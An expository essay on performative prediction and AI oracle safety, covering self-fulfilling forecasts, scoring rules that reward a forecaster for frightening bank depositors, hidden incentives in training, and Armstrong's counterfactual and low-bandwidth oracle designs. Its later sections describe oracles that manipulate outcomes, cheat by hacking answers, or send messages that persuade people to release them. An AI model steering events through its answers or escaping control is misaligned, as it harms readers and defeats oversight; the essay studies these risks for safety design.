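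Evidence from real votes matters more than evidence from an online game, because losing a dollar is not much like queuing at a polling station. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had made the national result public. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting*, used the reform that ended this arrangement to measure its effects. Westwood and colleagues cite the 2015 paper's estimate that knowing the exit polls cut turnout by 12 percentage points. That is a very large effect, but an ordinary forecast should have a smaller one, because an exit poll leaves almost no doubt about who has won.

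Bursztyn and colleagues studied Swiss referendums and found that turnout rose sharply just after the release of a poll showing a closer race. The effect was largest where newspapers covered the polls most, which makes it more likely that the polls caused it. Close polls also raised the losing side's share of the vote, as in Simon's underdog effect. The researchers judge these effects large enough to reverse important results in plausible circumstances.

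Other studies have had mixed results. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed people polls before elections for US state governors in 2010. The polls changed beliefs about how close the race was but not turnout, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the two. The researchers warn that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls moved people's beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found that messages meant to make a race seem closer did raise turnout. Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public*, showed real forecasts to 1,327 people during the 2022 US midterms. The forecasts slightly raised people's intentions to take part, but the study didn't measure votes. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review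 describes evidence for bandwagons, from a study in which early rankings gave front-runners large and lasting advantages in local and national elections.

Published forecasts can probably affect turnout when they are widely reported and change people's minds about how close a race is. But a pollster can't tell from this evidence how large the effect will be in his election, or even which candidate it will help. If he publishes 50.8% for A to allow for an underdog effect that doesn't exist, A gets 52% and the adjustment has made his forecast wrong.

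Forecasts may also influence a few people whose decisions matter more than a single vote. Westwood and colleagues note that James Comey, then director of the FBI, was certain Clinton would win in 2016 when he told Congress that he was reopening the investigation into her emails. A pollster could not estimate from past elections how one official will react to one forecast.

### When more than one forecast would come true

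With an underdog effect, f falls as p rises, so its graph can cross the diagonal only once. A bandwagon effect can produce several crossings. For example, many people might like a third candidate but vote for her only if she has a chance. If the pollster says she has 10% support, most of her admirers desert her and she gets 10%, but if he says 35%, they stay and she gets 35%. For both forecasts to be self-consistent, each extra point in the forecast between 10% and 35% must win her, on average, one extra point of the vote. The experiments on turnout found much weaker effects, but voters trying not to waste their votes might react that strongly.

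If the pollster's only objective is a correct forecast, that objective doesn't determine which figure he should publish, because either would be correct. He might choose the figure he prefers politically or the one that comes to mind first, and a scoring rule may favour one of them for reasons unrelated to the voters. Checking the forecast against the result wouldn't reveal why that figure was chosen.

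In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) is concerned with what an oracle, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions, could do with a choice between self-consistent answers. Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people, since people ask questions in order to act on the answers, and instead tries to remove the oracle's choice.

In the main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A confident answer brings in money and effort, and a gloomy one drives them away. The self-consistent forecasts, which stay accurate after people react to them, are 10%, 80% and 90%. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower figure would move her chance towards 10% and a slightly higher one would move it towards 90%. If the oracle gives no answer, her chance is 40%.

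Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. If the oracle announces the set C, her chance of success is f(C). The empty set means no answer, so f of the empty set is 40%. Requiring only that f(C) fall in C would still leave the oracle to choose between the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90%, since both meet the requirement. The whole range from 0% to 100% always meets it too, but she would learn nothing from it.

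The stricter condition, which Heitzig calls strong self-consistency, allows for a founder who narrows the answer down and acts on only part of it:

C = { f(S) : S is any part of C }.

An acceptable answer is a set of probabilities that meets two conditions. Whichever part of the set she acts on, the resulting chance must be in the set, and every probability in the set must result from acting on some part of it. The empty set is part of every set, and acting on it leaves the chance at the 40% baseline, so every acceptable answer must include 40%.

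To find such a set, let F(C) be the set of all chances that parts of C would produce. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C can never shrink F(C). By a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, this is enough to guarantee a smallest set with F(C) = C, which they call the least fixed point. To prove this, let L be the overlap of all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C.

- L lies inside each of these sets, so F(L) lies inside each of them too, and therefore inside L.
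- Applying F once more puts F(F(L)) inside F(L). So F(L) is one of the sets whose overlap is L, and L lies inside F(L).

F(L) and L each contain the other, so F(L) = L. Any other solution is also one of the overlapping sets, so it contains L. Heitzig would have the oracle report L, the smallest solution, so the oracle has no choice about what to report.

In practice, one can build up the set starting from no answer. For the founder, no answer produces 40%, announcing 40% produces 31%, and announcing both produces 27%. Continuing gives every value from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated values up to 40%. This set is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only intervals. The interval is easy to describe under three conditions: f is continuous for single numbers, a higher forecast never lowers the chance, and the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions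 to the numbers in it. It then runs from the no-answer baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly announcing the latest result. The founder breaks the last condition because vague answers unsettle her, but her interval is still 10% to 40%.

### What the set costs

The oracle has to predict how people would react to answers that it will never give. If each answer is a set of whole-percentage probabilities, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible answers. Allowing only intervals cuts this to 5,151, and under the simplifying conditions the oracle needs only the baseline and the reactions to single numbers. But each question produces evidence about the reaction to only one answer. Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem. This is a serious problem for a method meant to remove discretion, because an oracle that wanted a particular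 result could follow the selection rule exactly and still bring that result about by misstating reactions that nobody can check.

A small error in the baseline can also change the answer completely. The founder's interval would be 10% to 79% with a baseline of 79%, but 81% to 90% with a baseline of 81%. The baseline is a prediction of what would happen if the founder received no answer. Heitzig objects to giving her only that prediction, because she does read the answer, but the method still depends on the prediction being accurate.

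The set can also be less informative than a single correct number. Heitzig extends the method to quantities such as vote shares, so a pollster could use it. In the example where A's private figure is 52%, the set must include 52%, then 49% (the reaction to 52%), then 53.5% (the reaction to 49%), and so on in ever wider swings until the formula stops applying. The interval would not show who will win, although the pollster could have published 50.8% and been right. With an underdog effect a third as strong, the interval would be 51% to 52%, which would still be useful.

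Whether a wide interval helps depends on the asker's decision. An investor who puts in money only when the chance of success is above 50% knows not to invest if the answer is 10% to 40%. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed set, which must include every self-consistent forecast. For the founder, it runs from 10% to 90%, so the investor can't use it to decide, but might conclude that a great deal depends on what other investors believe. Members of the public may not take in a range at all. In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, adding a margin of error to the expected vote share did not change people's judgments of the race or how certain they were about it.

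The choice between the two sets also affects the founder's chance of success. Under the reactions Heitzig assumes, she has about a 22% chance if the oracle announces 10% to 40% and about a 41% chance if it announces 10% to 90%. So the smaller set does her more harm than silence would. The designer still has to decide which rule the oracle follows, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision". But the designer decides once, openly, before anyone knows which startups the rule will affect. This is safer than letting the oracle decide each time.

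A friend of the founder would say 90%. It would be true once announced, and she would be far better off than with either set. Here an outcome objective picks out the best of several true answers. But an oracle that picks answers for their results could also say 10% if it preferred the startup to fail, and its forecast would be just as accurate. Heitzig's rule takes that power away from the oracle, but it also gives up the founder's 90% chance of success.

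## The bank-run forecaster paid for accuracy

Heitzig's rule guards against an oracle that prefers one future to another. But a forecaster who starts with no such preference can acquire one by being paid for accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the forecast is performative, meaning that announcing it changes the probability of the event. The forecaster in their example is an AI system, but a person paid the same way would have the same incentive. Suppose she has no money in the bank, doesn't care whether it fails, and wants only to maximize her expected accuracy score.

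### What each forecast earns

If she announces a probability p, the real probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Any other figure is wrong once she announces it. If she says 30%, for example, the real chance is 24.6%.

Her pay is the quadratic score, which is 1 minus Brier's penalty. Writing q for the real probability f(p), her expected score is

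1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

The first deduction is for how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when a run is as likely as not. The second is for the forecaster's error. The newspaper's forecaster can reduce both, while a weather forecaster can reduce only the second because she can't make rain more predictable.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance | Lost to unpredictability | Lost to error | Expected score |
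|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.180 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.480 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.180 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The forecaster earns the most by announcing that a run is certain. The real chance is then 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946, so she overstates it by 5.4 percentage points. That error reduces her pay by 0.006. But her announcement also frightens more depositors into withdrawing, which makes the event easier to predict and adds 0.078 to her pay compared with announcing 90%. If she prefers to keep the bank open, her best announcement is about 3%, which earns 0.844. The score-maximising forecast is the announcement with the highest expected score once we count its own effect on the event. Here it is 100%, which isn't self-consistent.

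Suppose the newspaper pays the forecaster £1,000 a point. She then earns £72 more on average by announcing that a run is certain than by announcing an honest 10%, but her announcement raises the chance of a run from 10% to 94.6%. The depositors' losses don't enter her calculation. Requiring her to publish only self-consistent forecasts wouldn't protect them either, because 10% and 90% are both self-consistent and both pay £820 on average.

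### How a score creates a stake

Once the forecaster has announced 90%, she scores 0.98 if there is a run and −0.62 if there isn't. She is 1.60 points better off if there is a run, much as if she had bet on it. For any forecast p, the difference is 4p − 2, so her stake in the outcome is zero at 50% and grows as she becomes more confident either way.

No scoring formula can entirely remove her stake in whether the run happens. If her pay were the same either way, it couldn't reward her for predicting correctly. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the higher the probability she announces, the more she stands to gain from a run, so at most one forecast leaves her indifferent to whether it happens.

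The stake explains why an honest forecast is almost never the best paid. Suppose she raises her forecast from 90% to 91%, and the real chance becomes 90.6%. The error of 0.4 points lowers her pay by 0.00003, while the gain in predictability raises it by about 0.01. The loss grows with the square of the exaggeration and the gain grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration in the right direction raises her pay, unless she has no stake at that forecast or no influence there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class, the probability is zero that a score-maximising forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is self-consistent.

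Even when only one forecast is self-consistent, the forecaster can earn more by announcing a different one. If announcing p makes the real chance 0.95p + 0.025, only 50% is self-consistent, and announcing it earns the forecaster 0.5. Announcing 100% makes the real chance 97.5% and earns the forecaster 0.95.

The forecaster is less tempted to misreport when her influence is weaker. Her influence is the most that the real chance can move for each point she adds to the forecast. Under the quadratic score for a yes-or-no event, the error in a score-maximising forecast is at most her influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. "Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the subject to machine learning, uses a biased coin as an example. Suppose heads has a real chance of 70% when the forecast is 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds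 a fifth of a point to that chance. The self-consistent forecast is then 75%, but the highest-scoring one is 83.3%, which makes the real chance 76.7%. The error of 6.7 points is a fifth of the 33.3 points between the forecast and 50%. Her expected score rises only from 0.625 to 0.633, so she gains very little from misleading her readers by a noticeable amount.

### Can a different formula help?

Most work on scoring rules has excluded cases where the forecaster can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that the forecaster has no such influence.

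The newspaper could add a bonus of 0.1 whenever the bank survives. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the formula is still strictly proper for events that the forecaster can't affect. She would now do best to announce about 3%, which would earn about 0.94, compared with about 0.90 for announcing that a run is certain. Depositors would be much safer, though she would still be understating the real chance, which would be about 8%. But the bonus rewards an outcome, so the newspaper had to know which outcome it wanted. A strictly proper formula doesn't ensure that this outcome is a good one, since an editor who wanted the bank to fail could add a bonus for failure instead and the formula would still be strictly proper.

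A more ambitious remedy is to design the formula so that lying never pays much. For yes-or-no events, if the best-paid forecast isn't 0% or 100%, its error equals

influence × stake ÷ the rate at which the stake grows with the forecast,

where influence is measured at that forecast. If the stake grows exponentially, the ratio of stake to growth is the same everywhere, and the designer can make it as small as she likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this brings the score-maximising forecast arbitrarily close to the real probability, as long as the designer knows an upper limit on the influence.

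The payments become absurdly uneven. Suppose that changing the forecast by one point changes the chance of a bank run by at most half a point, and that the newspaper wants the forecaster's error to stay below one percentage point. Under an exponential payment formula, a small mistake near 67% would cost her about 4,000 times as much as the same mistake near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody can sensibly pay an expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other, and that an AI system trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes were small. They also prove that under any formula that guarantees a maximum error, the variation in stakes must grow at least exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

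Under the exponential formula, the forecaster still cares whether the bank fails. One version always rewards her more if there is a run, so she would choose a forecast near 90%, while the reverse version always rewards her more for calm and would lead her to choose one near 10%. Both forecasts would be nearly honest, but by choosing the version, the designer would in effect have decided whether the bank was likely to fail.

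The exponential formula relies on a forecast for a single event being wrong in only two ways, too high or too low. With three or more possible outcomes, the forecaster can also shift probability between any two of them, and no proper scoring rule keeps the errors small enough in every direction to make her even nearly honest. The error the designer must tolerate shrinks only in proportion to her influence.

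Chan (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, which gives a simple class of formulas that discourages manipulation. Chan's model also allows for audits of the forecaster. But it covers only yes-or-no events, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that it assumes particular forms of the reaction function. To rely on the result, the newspaper would need to know that its readers reacted in one of those ways.

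To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, and found the forecast that maximised the quadratic score for each. They abandoned 52 cases that took too long to compute. In the other 948, the average distance between the forecast and the real probabilities was 0.100, which could mean putting one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another about 7 too low. The middle half of the distances fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the position of the self-consistent forecast mattered more. These random functions give the forecaster a great deal of influence, so the average isn't an estimate of the error in real forecasts of elections or banks.

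### Fitting the forecast to what happened

The calculation so far assumes that the forecaster compares possible announcements, including their effects, and picks the one that pays best. Many machine-learning systems don't make this comparison, because their training adjusts each forecast towards the result that followed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected error when each is tested on the data it produces itself. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected error on the data that this model produces. When probability forecasts are scored by a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

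Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks. Each month it publishes one forecast for all of them, using the share that had a run the month before. If it starts at 50%, the forecast falls to 48%, then 45%, and eventually settles at 10%. If it starts at 65%, the forecast rises to 66%, then 67%, and eventually settles at 90%. The 60% forecast is self-consistent too, but it's unstable, like the founder's 80%. The newspaper never reaches the certain run that would score best.

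The training method determines whether a system that announces a 95% chance of a run learns to lower or raise that forecast. Runs occur 92.8% of the time after that announcement, so a method that fits the forecast to the results lowers it. A method that tries several forecasts and compares their scores raises it, because 96% scores 0.872 and 95% scores 0.865. Only the second method accounts for the forecast's effect on the results.

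Oesterheld and colleagues sort common training methods by whether they lead to self-consistent or score-maximising forecasts. The usual kind of gradient training calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored on the outcome that occurred, and adjusts the system accordingly. When it converges, it produces self-consistent forecasts. Policy-gradient methods, which make a system more likely to repeat outputs that scored well, favour the score-maximising forecast instead. So does training a system to estimate the score of each possible forecast and pick the highest. Someone who trains many forecasters in the usual way and keeps the one with the best total score can reintroduce the same incentive without noticing.

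Repeated fitting doesn't always converge. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of an event that is certain when the forecast is below 50% and impossible when it is 50% or above. A forecaster who keeps publishing the last result as the next forecast will alternate between 100% and 0% and be completely wrong every time. The forecast with the best score is 50%, even though the event then never happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that retraining converges when influence is weak, provided the measure of error is smooth and curves steeply enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee disappears if any one of these conditions fails. Under somewhat different conditions, the stable and optimal models also lie close together, and they get closer as the influence weakens.

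A newer result, from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), also covers strong influence. It assumes that part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item that a website recommends. However small this stable signal is, repeated retraining converges to its direction if the designer adds a suitable penalty on the model's parameters. That direction may be enough to rank items, but depositors need a probability. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that adding such a penalty to a scoring rule makes the rule improper, so it would no longer reward honest forecasts even of things the forecast can't affect, such as the weather.

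Fitting removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the forecaster can still do harm. In the bank example, starting with a guess of 65% instead of 50% leads to nine in ten banks failing instead of one in ten. Nobody chose that result, and anyone who checked the final forecasts against events would find them accurate.

### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company whose machine can predict almost anything. The staff disagree about whether it will start to steer events. An intern worries that several different predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine merely adjusts its outputs to look more like what has happened, and might keep changing its predictions without ever finding a self-fulfilling one. Demski didn't intend any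 of the characters to have the whole answer.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, took a position close to the mathematician's and offered $100 to anyone who could explain clearly how it might go wrong. Maxwell argues that a learning system has no special awareness of itself. It may have learned that a machine called Predict-O-Matic makes good predictions, but it treats that machine like any other object. Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who is about to write that a company's shares will still be overpriced in a month. She realises that her column will make investors sell, so she looks for a column that will still be true after they have read it. Ordinary prediction doesn't include that extra search.

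Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training tends to favour simple models. If the data contain enough information about the machine, the system needs both machinery for making predictions and a description of that machinery. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and a system built that way would in effect have identified itself. Maxwell answered that a system doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people don't understand brains merely by having one.

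Lukas Finnveden's objection was more productive because it showed that the two sides had different kinds of training in mind. If engineers train the machine on a fixed set of old questions and answers, its predictions can't change those answers, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably behave as Maxwell expected. If they instead have it predict the future and reward it for being right, training will favour versions that account for their own effects. Maxwell conceded that he had been thinking of the first kind. The later work on scoring rules supports Finnveden's distinction but changes the conclusion. A machine rewarded for predicting the future correctly would tend to make whichever forecasts maximise its score, and these usually aren't self-consistent.

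Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, gave a model in which a learner that does not account for its own influence falls into a self-fulfilling pattern. In each round the learner predicts A or B. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The learner treats the frequency of A as fixed, estimates it from past rounds, and predicts A that often. If it predicts A in half the rounds, A occurs in 49.5% of them, so its estimate falls slightly, it predicts A less often, and A becomes less frequent. In the long run it predicts only B. The learner never compares A with B, though predicting A every time would have been right 99% of the time and A might have been much better for everyone.

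These arguments don't settle what happens when engineers train an oracle on old data and then publish its answers. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of the researchers behind the bank-run example, point out that old data contain no cases in which the oracle's answer affected the result. An oracle that ignores its own effects and one that takes them into account would therefore perform identically in training. They call the first kind "consequence-blind" and say that nobody yet knows how to make training more likely to produce it. They think it plausible that many training procedures will produce an oracle that treats each question separately and doesn't distort one answer to make later questions easier. But they have no way to ensure this, and such an oracle could still exaggerate on a single question, as the bank forecaster does.

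### Small experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how learning systems behave when they could improve their scores by changing their own data. A system has an incentive to change its data if doing so would raise its score. They call the incentive hidden if the system learns as though it weren't there. They asked whether changing the training method, but not how the system is scored, could make it start acting on a hidden incentive.

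In one test, a system repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one of the numbers is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. A deliberately bad guess therefore makes the next round easier. Systems trained by ordinary gradient methods almost never exploited this.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning AI systems. It runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. No individual learner looks ahead, but one that happens to make its own questions easier is more likely to be copied. With large populations, the systems often made the bad guess. The researchers had changed only how learners were selected, not how accuracy was measured.

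A second test shows that an outer round of selection isn't always necessary. In each round the system either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by a full point. The system's objective was to maximise only its current reward, so it should always have defected. Yet in three of five runs, a standard method that estimates the value of each action kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because its actions tended to repeat, it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were high. It then attributed to the present action a reward that the previous one had earned. This mistake about cause and effect produced behaviour that looks like planning for the future.

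The proposed remedy, context swapping, repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefits from its actions. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training, although with small populations and very frequent selection the systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a system learns to predict which news articles people will click. The simulated users become more interested in topics they are shown, and they use the service less if they dislike what they see. With population-based training, the system became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, systems trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate systems trained without it. The researchers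 chose how users would react, so the simulation can't show how much real recommendation systems change people. It does show that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the incentive to change users.

### The leaper whose confidence comes true

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in a case that involves no advice. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves describes a man about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him jump, so that his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Greaves asks how confident he should be.

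His reaction function is f(p) = p, so every degree of confidence is self-consistent. If he is 20% confident of success, he has a 20% chance of it, and at 80% confidence he has an 80% chance. He can't choose a degree of confidence on the evidence alone. His expected accuracy under the quadratic score rises from 0.50 at 50% confidence to 0.68 at 80% and a perfect 1 at 100%, but being certain that he will fall also scores 1. Wanting to live gives him an excellent reason to prefer being certain of success, but that reason has nothing to do with accuracy.

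Greaves compares several theories of how beliefs should aim at accuracy. On an evidential theory, the man asks how accurate he could expect to be given that he held each belief, so he favours the two extremes. On one causal theory, he takes his present chance as given and asks which belief would fit it best, so whatever confidence he already has is acceptable. Oesterheld and colleagues link the evidential theory to score-maximising forecasts and this causal theory to self-consistent ones.

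Another of Greaves's cases makes choosing beliefs for their accuracy look much worse. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is sure that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is sure that the child isn't there, all ten will come out. Under Brier's scoring rule, if she believes what she sees, her penalty is 0 for the first child and 0.5 for each of the others, or 5 in total. If she denies it, her penalty is 2 for the first child and 0 for the rest. Her beliefs are therefore more accurate overall if she rejects the evidence of her own eyes. A forecaster whose pay depends on her total score over many questions could be in the same position, if a false answer to one question made the others easier to predict.

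Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019) that the state of having a belief should be assessed separately from the act of adopting it. An act is good if it brings about good results, but a belief is supposed to fit the world, not to make itself true. They argue that rational belief depends on the assessment of states. On this view, Emily should believe that the child is there, even though denying it would lead to a better total score. That seems right for her, and a newspaper could reasonably ask the same of its forecaster. But the view doesn't tell the leaper how confident to be, since every degree of confidence fits the chance that it gives him.

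## The oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

The bank forecaster profits from frightening depositors because her pay depends on what happens after they read her forecast. No scoring formula fully fixes this, but the newspaper could change which forecasts it pays for. Suppose it holds a lottery each time she submits one. Nine times out of ten, it prints the forecast and pays her nothing. Otherwise, it locks the forecast in a safe, waits to see whether the bank has a run, and pays her the quadratic score.

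Suppose also that the chance of a run is 12% when no forecast appears. A forecast of 100% can't frighten anyone if it is locked in a safe, so its expected score is −0.76, while a forecast of 12% has an expected score of 0.79. On printing days she earns nothing whatever she writes. She has to write before the lottery takes place, so she writes 12%, and readers usually see that figure. It is a counterfactual answer, meaning one that states what would happen if nobody read it.

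Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this arrangement for oracles, but the idea of an oracle is older. In *Re: Passive AI* (2005), a message to a mailing list, Bostrom suggested that it might be easier to tell a machine to answer questions within strict limits than to tell it how to remake the world well. For example, it could be told to find the most accurate answer it can in five seconds and print it on ten pages. He was replying to Michael Wilson, who had warned that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it reshape the world through the person who carries the plan out. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined several ways of controlling an oracle and found that even this narrow kind of AI presents considerable challenges.

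### Why the best answer ignores its readers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one message would persuade people to release it, and that it would get more reward by getting out than by answering well. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would send that message.

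In their design, the asker asks a question about something measurable, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle writes down a number. A random event then decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people do, but only after the system has given the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs, which means that nobody reads the number, and an automatic system waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for being close to it.

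Let h be the chance that the answer stays hidden, and let o be the oracle's answer. When the answer stays hidden, the true value has some average m and some variance v. If the automatic system penalises the squared error, the oracle's expected reward is

−h × [v + (m − o)²].

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer o, so o cannot change m or v in those cases. The oracle can affect only the last term, which is zero when o equals m. Its best answer is therefore m, the expected value given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because its reward is already fixed at zero when they read the message.

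The oracle must have no influence over the lottery. With this penalty, the highest possible reward is zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by getting every answer read.

The same method covers other kinds of question, such as which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. Suppose the oracle names an outcome and a probability o, and receives 2o − o² if the outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. If the outcome's real chance is q, the oracle does best by reporting q, which earns q² on average. This average is highest for the most likely outcome, so the oracle names that one.

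*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with a coin toss. People read the answer only on heads, when the reward is zero. On tails, a machine gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the world where people read the answer beside the world where they don't. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people do.

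### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read a forecast, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody read.

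The trained network forecasts 6 for the company that earns 6 when nobody reads the forecast. Once that forecast is public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast p must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5.

As training went on, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not. More training wouldn't have helped, because the network was scored only on hidden forecasts and already got those right. If a company would earn u when nobody reads the forecast, the network forecasts u. Once that forecast is published, the company earns 1.3u, so the forecast is always too low by 0.3u. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the typical miss is about 4.4.

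For these companies, the counterfactual design isn't worth its drawbacks. Each company has only one self-consistent forecast, and a forecaster could reach it by publishing the last result each time, going from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, then 9.5, and eventually 10.5. The experiment confirms that a network can learn the counterfactual answer, but it doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation, because the network had no harmful forecast to choose.

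### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer and rewards the oracle for what happens afterwards, but limits it to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. In the extreme case, the oracle can say only "yes" or "no", and neither is likely to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

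Suppose the list contains 26 companies and the question is which one's shares will do best this week. The oracle could get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for naming the worst, and evenly spaced amounts for those in between. People who read the answer may buy the shares it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer when the oracle stays silent is still the best when it speaks.

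Suppose three shares would rise by 3%, 2% and 1% if the oracle said nothing. If naming a share adds half a percentage point to its rise, only the first share is a correct answer. If naming a share adds three points, whichever share the oracle names will rise the most, so the oracle chooses the winner. The short list limits the damage by restricting that choice to three outcomes.

Splitting a long answer between oracles brings back the danger that the list was meant to remove. If only five-bit messages are safe, an asker with 1,024 possible answers might get five of the ten bits from each of two oracles. Each half could be harmless on its own, but together they could form a message that gets both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting safe only if the asker can check and reward the first half before requesting the second.

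### The two designs on the same problem

Armstrong later compared these designs on a problem with more than one self-consistent answer. The oracle announces a number between −5 and 5, and the result depends partly on the announcement. Forecasts of −2 and 4 are self-consistent, but results are much noisier around 4. The problem also includes a cheat at 2.5, which represents an answer that scores perfectly because it hacks the system or tricks a person. When an answer stays hidden, the system announces 0 instead, and the result averages 1.

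| How the oracle chooses | What it ends up announcing | Average squared error once published |
|---|---|---|
| Averages past results, ignoring its own influence | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in 31% | 16 or 9 |
| Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Tries 101 numbers, a tenth apart, and keeps the best | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Predicts the result when its answer stays hidden | 1 | 2 |

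The oracle with 101 options scores best and is the only one that cheats, which it does by announcing 2.5. The oracle with 11 options can choose only whole numbers, so it was safe only because its list happened to omit the dangerous answer. The counterfactual oracle could have announced 2.5 but would not have gained reward by doing so, since it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer and an unread answer can't affect the result. Its published answer is less accurate than that of the oracle with 11 options, because announcing 1 moves the average result to 2.

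### An answer about another world

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because they describe "the wrong world". They assume that the asker never learns the answer, but she knows when she asks that she will read it. In Heitzig's startup example, the founder has a 40% chance as long as nobody tells her so. If she hears that figure, her chance falls to 31%. The pollster's private figure was also a counterfactual answer, and publishing it would have made candidate A lose the election.

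In *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong admits that the counterfactual oracle's answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". He replies elsewhere that this other world is at least easy to understand, whereas someone who doesn't know how people react to a forecast has no idea what a self-consistent one would be.

A reader who knows how the forecast affects the outcome can correct the counterfactual answer. For example, an investor who sees a public forecast of 6 and knows the rule for the 26 companies should expect a profit of 7.8. But real readers rarely know the rule, and if the investor publishes 7.8, the profit changes again.

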